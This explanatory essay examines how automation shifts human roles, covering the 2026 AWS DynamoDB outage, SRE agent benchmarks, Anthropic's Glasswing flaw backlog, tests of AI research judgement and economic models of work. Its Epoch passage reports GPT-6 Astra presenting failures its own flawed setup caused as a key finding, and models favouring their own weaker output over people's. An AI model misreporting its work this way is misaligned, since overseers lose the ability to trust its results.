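Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. A program that needs the database first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, to find the numerical addresses of the machines to contact. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and software updates them whenever machines fail or new ones join.

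AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that do this. The Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the updates continue if one copy fails. Late on 19 October, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, two of the copies clashed:

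1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it to one address after another. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor took the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the newest plan with its old one.
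4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This deleted the plan now in use and left the record with no addresses.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. It was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which protected it against another kind of failure.

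### Fourteen and a half hours of repair

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the outage to the DNS records |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair key internal tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the records |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new requests and begin restarting the machines that manage servers |
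| 5:28 am | New servers start again, but many later lack network connections |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic response to failed health checks |
| 1:50 pm | Starting new servers works normally again |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch the automatic response back on |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

Engineers restored the address records in 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage's total length. The loss of those records had set off other failures, which caused the rest of the outage.

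The longest of these affected new servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with it every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire while it was down. When the database came back, the program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. Engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

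Another program then had a backlog of network settings to send out, so some new servers started without working connections. These servers failed automatic health checks even when the equipment was sound. The system removed equipment from service when a check failed and put it back when the next one succeeded. This extra work overloaded the health checks and triggered another automatic response, which took whole groups of working machines out of use. Engineers stopped this by switching off that response.

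AWS's support site failed in a similar way. It had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had set it to skip an account check that didn't respond. But the check returned wrong information, so the site locked out legitimate customers. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections. It also planned to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove, to slow incoming work when queues grow long, and to test regularly whether the server manager can recover. People had to work out these changes, most of which are new rules for machines to follow.

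### What Bainbridge predicted

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this division of work in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can. People are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the rare and difficult ones. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, an essay for engineers who run websites, calls this the "left-over principle".

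Bainbridge also argued that people lose the skills they need for this work. An experienced operator can bring a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. Yet people take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

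Watching the machine doesn't preserve the skill. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so they need an alarm, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails.

The outage strongly supports the first point. AWS's programs handled the routine updates, but engineers had to deal with a broken state that the programs could not correct, and then with a collapse for which nobody had written instructions. Bainbridge had warned that written procedures can't cover every possibility, and that operators who rely on computer displays may lose them in an emergency. AWS's engineers did have to repair some of their own tools before they could continue.

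The evidence for loss of practice is much weaker. After the database came back, engineers needed nearly two hours to find a remedy for the server collapse. They may have been slow because they seldom do such work by hand, but a well-practiced team might have taken just as long with a failure that had no known remedy. A better test would compare teams that regularly rehearse failures with teams that don't.

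Bainbridge suggested such rehearsals, on a simulator or by letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training would have to teach general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge called it perhaps the "final irony" that operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. AWS's planned recovery tests will exercise its software without giving its engineers this kind of practice.

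### Failures that nobody counts

Automation also prevents many failures. Nobody could keep hundreds of thousands of address records up to date by hand, and AWS's software normally redirects traffic from a broken machine before most customers notice. AWS publishes these summaries only for failures with broad and significant effects, so its public list leaves out the faults that automation handled before they had such effects.

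Whether automated repair reduces downtime depends on how far the rare remaining failure spreads, as well as on how many failures automation prevents. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 small faults a year, each affecting 1% of its customers, and people take half an hour to fix each one. The average customer loses 50 hours of service a year. If automation fixes all but one of the faults almost instantly, and the exception takes down the whole service for 15 hours, the average customer loses 15 hours. But if each small fault had affected only 0.1% of customers, the average customer would have lost 5 hours under manual repair, and automation would have made things worse.

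In both cases, the engineers go from 10,000 repairs a year to one. Automation can therefore reduce total harm and still leave people less prepared for the failures that remain. Kitchen Soap quotes the safety researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who say designers should attempt full automation only when they can anticipate every condition. This seems too strict, since it would rule out automation that fails occasionally but does far less damage than manual work would.

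A company can also automate part of the work while keeping people in practice. An essay published by O'Reilly describes how the online marketplace Etsy used one program to flag unusual measurements and another to find graphs that resembled one an engineer had chosen. The engineer still had to work out the cause, though AI agents can now do some of that diagnosis too.

### Agents are better at finding faults than at fixing them in time

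In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 failures in running cloud software. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services working. Depending on the agent and model, they correctly diagnosed 38–73% of the failures and fixed 40–79%. The fix rates may be slightly higher because a restart can sometimes restore a service even when nobody has identified the fault. But without the right diagnosis, the same failure may return.

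The agents did well on faults in applications but much worse on faults in hardware or operating systems and on some more complex failures. Results differed by up to 40% between types of failure. The test includes collapses like the one in AWS's server manager. In one such collapse, a brief overload makes requests time out, and each request is then retried up to 30 times, which keeps the system overloaded after the original cause has gone. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

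Most tests of this kind start with a healthy system, introduce one fault and tell the agent to fix it. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) made the task more like a difficult day at work by introducing about 60 faults in an hour, with about six active at a time, and not telling the agent when each began. Many came from plausible code changes that had passed the usual automatic tests. The agent could look at the alerts and act every two minutes.

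An agent earns a third of a point for linking the alerts to a fault, a third for finding the exact cause and a third for repairing it. An agent that found the cause of every fault but repaired none would score 66.7 out of 100. The best of ten methods scored 41.3. Agents often linked the alerts and found the cause, but almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active.

That last result partly reflects how little time the agents had, because the test removed each fault after only 4 to 12 minutes. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes just to identify the source of their outage, so they might have failed this test as well. The test shows that agents can't yet keep up with many short, overlapping faults, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a single failure that lasts for hours.

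Meta has used an agent called Diviner in several thousand real incidents. According to *Diviner* (2026), the agent found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. In incidents where teams used it, the time from detecting a problem to bringing it under control was about 52% shorter, but people did only about 15% less work before that point. These are Meta's own figures, and the teams that used Diviner may have differed from the others in other ways.

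The gap between the two savings suggests that a good lead shortens the search even when people still do most of the work. A wrong repair can prolong the outage or start another one, which is worse than the time lost to a wrong lead. If Diviner applied a fix after every diagnosis, over half of its fixes would miss the exact cause. Diviner's developers argue that an agent can reason freely, but people should control what evidence it accepts and what it permanently adds to its knowledge.

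Companies can also limit what an agent may do. Tian and colleagues block actions such as deleting the whole test system and halve an agent's score if it tries one. They also count repairs to services that the fault could not have affected. Such limits catch obviously dangerous actions, but they don't show whether restarting a particular server will help. AWS's engineers faced that question at four in the morning, when they restarted only selected machines to avoid making the collapse worse. An agent running on the same cloud might have been unavailable then.

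Diagnosis may soon need less human design. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) finds that a model with simple tools diagnoses faults better than agents whose developers prescribed the steps. In one such agent, a program lists possible causes and a model ranks them, so the model cannot pick a cause that the program left out.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Unlike a fault that causes an outage, a security flaw can go unnoticed for years until someone looks for it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find such flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was reporting that progress was limited by checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and no longer by finding them.

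Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source part of this work. On 2 November it showed:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

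A separate public ledger lists fewer fixes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's 629 fixes include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 12% of the reported flaws according to the dashboard, or about 4% according to the ledger.

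VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) highlights that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. That makes progress look slower than it was, because the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 fixes Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in the debate. Anthropic has one too, since it sells the models that find the flaws.

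The backlog is still growing quickly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the dashboard's figures copied in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23, so the number without a fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken or duplicate others, and Anthropic may not notice every fix.

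The danger posed by the backlog is also unclear. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. But as more people search with AI, attackers become more likely to find unfixed flaws. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, so different searches are already finding many of the same flaws.

### Which steps a machine could take over

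Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real and matters before anyone fixes it. Outside firms reproduce each flaw for Anthropic, judge how serious it is and write a report. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" for this work. The new service skips human review and sends reports to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with their reports of serious flaws.

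This saves Anthropic's reviewers time, but maintainers may have to do the checking instead. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, published 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic. The project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed nine. This is only one project, but its confirmation rate is far below the outside firms' 94%, partly because the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers already know about it or don't plan to fix it.

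A machine could do much of the checking. If a model supplies an input meant to crash the software, another program can test whether it does. Judging how much the crash matters is harder, because it depends on how people use the software. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Checking flaws carefully before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. Cornelißen's own, much smaller AI-assisted project verified each flaw first, and maintainers fixed 80% of the 120 it reported.

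Writing the fix is probably not the main delay. Anthropic already sends a proposed fix with its reports where it can. In the three weeks after it released a security tool for companies, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic also fixed that many in its own systems. Some of these fixes may have been easy, and the totals don't show how many flaws remain. A company can assign staff to its own code, but an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design fixes. As of May, a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure could include only flaws that had already been fixed.

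A program can also do part of the testing of a fix, by confirming that the attack no longer works and that the software still passes its usual tests. But the faults Tian and colleagues describe had passed such tests too, so a maintainer has reason to worry that a fix will break something for users. Better tests would reduce this risk, and agents can help write them. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and volunteers may not want to leave that decision to the company that sent the report.

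The last step is installing the fix, but Anthropic's dashboard counts a fix even if few people have installed it. Automatic updates can handle many phones and browsers, but the operator of a power station can't restart its equipment whenever a new version appears. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes an exception for such systems, and for flaws whose repair requires changing a shared technical standard. The organisations that use a standard would still have to agree on a new version, even if a model could draft it in minutes.

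From January 2027, Anthropic will generally give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws before it makes them public. It argues that models can now help write fixes and that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Once a fix is available, it will wait 30 days, down from 45, before sharing the full technical details. Many users may need longer than that to install the fix. Poireault's magazine reported in October that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings company Moody's.

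## Choosing research directions and inventing new methods: tests of AI against experts

Many people who expect machines to take over monitoring and repair still expect humans to do the inventing. Anthropic says its staff are still better than Claude at picking important problems, deciding which findings to believe and recognising when to abandon an approach. AI researchers call this judgement "research taste", and several groups have recently tested AI models for it.

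A sample task from the test *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows four separate parts of invention. The task is to pick web text in nine languages for training a small language model. A researcher has to choose the next experiment, such as filtering out spam or repeating the scarce Zulu text. If the trained model then predicts text slightly better, the researcher has to judge whether the change helped or the run was lucky. Further progress may need a way of selecting text that nobody has tried. And before any of this, someone has to set the goal. The designers chose to count all nine languages equally, although the pool holds over 100 times as much Mandarin as Zulu.

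### Choosing the next experiment

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended tasks, including choosing training data, training small models and making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can have seen the answers. The person or model taking the test only describes experiments. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, so a good programmer can't pass as a good researcher. Nobody tells the agent whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time over five days.

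The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the models.

The main measure is how much chip time each side needs to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between tasks. The comparison disadvantages the models because it sets their average attempt against the best of about three experts. It also excludes cost. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent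 and the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Both trends can be real, because the last improvements take the most time. Suppose the best expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that uses all 40 hours and ends at 95% has a multiplier of 0.5, since the expert got that far in half the time. A model that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, which is twice as high even though its result is only about 5% better.

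The multiplier still affects whether gains can feed further gains. A researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments gets twice as much out of the same chips, which eases what may be the tightest bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out when they estimated that AI's help with research was too weak for progress to speed up by itself. Jaffe and Sherburn add it and find that the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments took less than about 30% of spending. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that results from one chip carry over to a whole AI company.

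### When nobody supplies the score

TasteVal's biggest omission is that it does not test the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and spent about 30 hours designing and building each task. They also supplied a score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate and varies little by chance. Researchers at the leading companies often have to work out for themselves what would count as progress.

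To see how much the score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks. The models then knew only that a hidden score existed, and usually built their own tests to estimate it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the score, so they might have lost just as much without it. If Opus 5.5 also lost half its multiplier, it would be roughly level with the best expert.

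Anthropic compared Claude models' suggestions for the next step in real research with its researchers' own choices, using records of its staff working with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a step that led the work off course for a while. Several Claude models saw only what had happened up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

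Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, and Mythos Preview kept its 64% win rate on the first kind and won 20% of the second. It would beat the researchers overall only if they had gone wrong in more than about 68% of the moments (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% = 50%).

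The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the selection of moments was the same for both models. It suggests that Claude is getting better at spotting how to recover when work is going badly. A researcher could already benefit from asking it for a second opinion, but would have to recognise whether Claude's next step was better than their own without knowing how the work would turn out.

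### Judging what a result means

In TasteVal, models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. Training the same model twice with different random starting numbers gives slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment, then ignored any single improvement that was smaller than the variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In the NanoGPT contest, the best agents did repeat borderline tests, perhaps because the contest requires enough runs to rule out luck.

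Models are also only partway to predicting the results of experiments, which would let them skip some. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier scores. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, they would close 90% of that gap by late 2030.

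Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which usually can't be scored automatically. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. The best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

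One mistake by GPT-6 Astra was a clear failure of judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. A person who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

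The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that let such a model choose between the two would sometimes replace good work with worse. The same bias could have helped Claude in Anthropic's comparison, where Claude was also the judge, though the judge sided with the researchers on most of their strong moves.

Epoch's results come from one organisation with its own standards, and the average understates how much of its work AI can do. Hong and her co-authors removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. If Epoch keeps removing tasks models can do, the average could stay below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

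### Neither side invented anything in forty hours

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined published methods, and a few changed the structure of a method. None contained a component that was missing from the research literature, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed experiments, found no such component either. This fits METR's view that none of the agents' four NanoGPT records relied on a deep idea.

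But the experts invented nothing either. Of their final submissions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% changed a method. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that people are better than models at having new ideas. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for anyone to develop a new idea, especially when known methods still raise the score. Another AI model, Fable 5.0, classified the models' submissions, so some labels may be wrong.

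Anthropic argues that AI research rarely depends on such ideas. Breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at this. If so, machines that never invent anything could still speed up a company's research a great deal. But the Transformer gave researchers years' worth of things to tune. Machines that can only tune would eventually run out of improvements that the last breakthrough made possible, as NanoGPT contestants ran out of tricks they could copy.

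### An algorithm that nobody asked for

Mathematics offers a much stronger example of a new idea from a machine. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced small savings but never lowered either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

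An internal Claude model discovered the central algorithm while an Anthropic employee was using it to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard to solve. Claude instead developed a faster way to solve that kind of problem, first for typical cases and then for every case. It produced 16 million tokens in the session, with no human input.

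The algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) when only a small share of the entries in the answer matters. Fast methods of matrix multiplication split the job into a branching tree of smaller multiplications, which together produce every entry. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the branches that the wanted entries don't need. This reduces the computation because many entries share the same branches. It wasn't obvious that the reduction would be large, since each entry needs many branches.

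Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. After Anthropic shared Claude's algorithm with them in September, they simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of its steps with already published results, and worked out further consequences. An Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Under TasteVal's labels, Claude's algorithm might count only as a variation of a known method, so those labels are a poor guide to an idea's value.

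The tiny drop in the exponents matters to theory because researchers had assumed it was impossible, and had used that assumption to explain why they failed to speed up many other problems. Their explanations relied on reductions, which turn one problem into another. If a fast method for problem B would also give a fast method for 3SUM, and 3SUM has no fast method, then B can't have one either.

Now that the assumption no longer holds, many of these recipes give faster algorithms for comparing tree-shaped data, such as the folded structure of RNA, and for many other problems. For some problems, the recipes work only in the opposite direction, so they don't give a faster algorithm. There is still no faster way to find three points on a line among n points in a plane, but researchers have lost a main reason for thinking that none exists.

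None of this saves computing time in practice yet. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by less than 2%, since a billion to the power 0.0008 is about 1.017. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers. These figures also leave out a fixed overhead that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so on any real list the new algorithm would be slower than the old one. They expect that researchers can improve the exponents, partly because many of the recipes waste some of the saving.

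The result shows that a model can produce an important idea that leading experts missed, but not how often this happens. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't report how many of the other cryptography problems yielded nothing useful. A proof checker can also confirm a mathematical idea whatever its source, which isn't possible for most ideas in AI research.

### Deciding what is worth wanting

In its session, Claude moved from the employee's question to a more important one, so a model can sometimes improve on the goal a person sets. Results are less encouraging in tests that ask models to compare or propose research directions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50%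 for guessing.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task even closer to setting goals, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and so decide what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. People therefore still have an advantage in designing evaluators, on which every layer of a self-improving stack depends.

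However, agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of this ability. The researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed with each other at first. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences and revise their scores, then kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

So far, models have clearly matched experts only at choosing the next experiment, and only when people supply the problem and a quick, reliable score. They are still worse than experts at judging results. In mathematics, a model has produced a new idea that experts had missed, but the tests in AI research show no comparable invention by models or experts. Better models could change all of this, because choosing experiments, judging results and inventing methods all depend on ability.

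Choosing goals also depends on authority. No experiment can establish that Zulu should count as much as Mandarin, because the answer depends on whom the model is for. Alman and Vassilevska Williams faced a similar choice when, working with Claude, they found algorithms with slightly lower exponents that were much more complicated. A program told to minimise the exponent would have kept these algorithms. The two researchers had the authority to leave them out of the paper, and did so because they wanted other people to understand the method.

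A model might learn to predict such preferences well enough that people could let it choose for them. They would be giving up authority by choice, and could take it back as long as they could still stop the model. They could also lose authority without deciding to. Planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents write, but Anthropic says that working with Claude has produced far more ideas and projects than its staff have time to pursue. If the staff ask Claude to rank the ideas and look only at the top few, Claude will have rejected most of them before a person considers any.

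## Economic models of whether people keep a role

A company may stop using people for work they still do better than a machine, or keep paying them for work a machine could do. Tests of ability aren't enough to predict which will happen, because the choice also depends on what the machines cost, what else they could be doing and who has to check them. Economists have built several models of this choice, which reach different conclusions about the future of human work mainly because they make different assumptions about what machines will remain unable to do.

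### Passing hard problems upward

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano modelled a firm as a hierarchy of problem solvers. Workers at the bottom finish the tasks they know how to do and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. The Claude Code team does something similar when it lets routine changes through and sends risky ones to a person.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this kind of firm. Suppose each worker gets one problem a week and can solve 80% of them, and each request for help takes a tenth of an expert's week. Fifty workers make ten requests a week, which keeps one expert fully busy. If the expert can solve 95% of all problems, the team solves 47.5 a week. The same 51 people working separately would solve about 41.

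If AI agents with the same knowledge replace the 50 workers, the team still solves 47.5 problems a week. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, so renting an agent costs what it would produce alone, or 0.8 of a solved problem a week. The 50 agents therefore cost 40, and the expert earns the other 7.5. If the agents improve until they can solve 90% of problems alone, one expert can support 100 of them but earns only 5 (95 − 90). At 94%, the expert supports about 167 agents and earns 1.7. Someone who could solve every problem would earn 10 in all three cases. Handling exceptions therefore stays well paid only for people who can solve many of the problems that the agents can't.

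AI can also enter at the top of the hierarchy. Once it can solve the problems the firm's experts solve, it answers the workers' questions, and the least knowledgeable experts go back to routine work. Something like this has happened at OpenAI, where researchers now ask agents instead of colleagues for help with broken experiments.

The most knowledgeable people gain whether AI is only as good as an ordinary worker or good enough to help the least knowledgeable. The least knowledgeable gain only in the second case. In the first, they have to compete with AI while the best experts turn to helping machines. Total output is higher when AI can work by itself than when it can only advise people, but the least knowledgeable benefit more from AI that only advises.

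All of this assumes that there are always more worthwhile tasks than people and machines can do. If computing power outgrows the supply of tasks, everyone who has less knowledge than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it can't solve.

The model has a serious gap on oversight because it assumes that workers always know when a problem remains unsolved and ask for help. But GPT-6 Astra presented the failures of its own experiment as a finding, and an agent that doesn't know it has failed won't ask for help. Someone then has to look for mistakes in work that seems finished, which takes much longer than answering questions.

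Ide and Talamàs also rank all knowledge on one scale, so a machine never supervises another machine, because both would know the same things. In practice, people use AI to check AI, and the checker finds bugs that the writer missed. *The Turing Valley* (2024) replaces the single scale with two kinds of knowledge, and a problem can require both. Suppose a person can meet 90% of the demands of the first kind and 50% of the second, while an AI system can meet 50% of the first and 90% of the second. If the two demands are unrelated, each can solve 45% of problems alone, and working separately they can solve 65% between them. If they can pool what they know, they solve 81% (0.9 × 0.9). People could then stay useful for repair even if AI solved more problems overall, as long as they knew things the AI didn't.

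Neither version says much about invention. As Ide and Talamàs point out, their model does not explain where the firm's tasks come from.

### New work to replace the old

People have lost many tasks to machines without running out of work. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, offers one explanation. In Ide and Talamàs's summary, automating a task puts downward pressure on wages, and cheaper labour then makes it more profitable to create new tasks in which people have an advantage.

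Suppose people do 60 kinds of task, and machines take over three of them each year. If businesses also create three new ones for people each year, the number stays at 60. But if machines can do two of the three new tasks from the start, the number falls by two a year and reaches zero after 30 years. To keep a role, people therefore need an advantage in the new tasks that lasts until the next ones appear.

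In these stacks, people have kept some of the new work, but a new kind of oversight can also pass to machines almost as soon as it becomes common. AlphaEvolve created the job of writing its evaluators, and people still seem much better than AI models at designing evaluations. Reviewing code written by agents was also a new task, but within seven months Anthropic's Claude Code team went from requiring a person to approve every change to dropping that rule.

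Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, deliberately leave new tasks out of their model. They give "repair the computer" as an example of a task that did not always exist. But in a model where every task is essential, adding one can reduce output, because the new task can hold up the rest. They prefer to think in terms of new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On this view, agents that search for better code are a new procedure for the old task of improving a tool, and people are not guaranteed a role in that task.

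### The scarce task earns the income

Jones and Tonetti expect people to stay important for a different reason. If machines get extremely good at some tasks but can't do others, the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit output, and whoever does them earns most of the income.

The two-task formula from earlier shows how this works. Output is 2 / (1/M + 1/H), where M is the machine input and H the human input. If both are 1, output is 1 and each task earns half of it. If M rises to 9 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.8. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a task's share of income is half of total output divided by the task's own input:

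human share = ½ × 1.8 / 1 = 90%

machine share = ½ × 1.8 / 9 = 10%

The person's income rises from 0.5 to 1.62, although the person does the same work as before. The machine task produces nine times as much, but its income falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

The 90% goes to the task as a whole and is divided among the people who do it. If workers who have lost other jobs move into the human task and double H to 2, total output rises to 3.27, but income per unit of human work falls from 1.62 to 1.34. An important job can also employ very few people. A company might depend completely on a few engineers who can recover its servers after a collapse.

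Jones and Tonetti find that what businesses pay for computers gives some support to the idea of weak links. The share of US private business income that went to information technology peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to about 3%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. We would expect this if computers and people are complements. But most of those computers could not do the tasks that people kept, so the figures may be a poor guide to AI that can.

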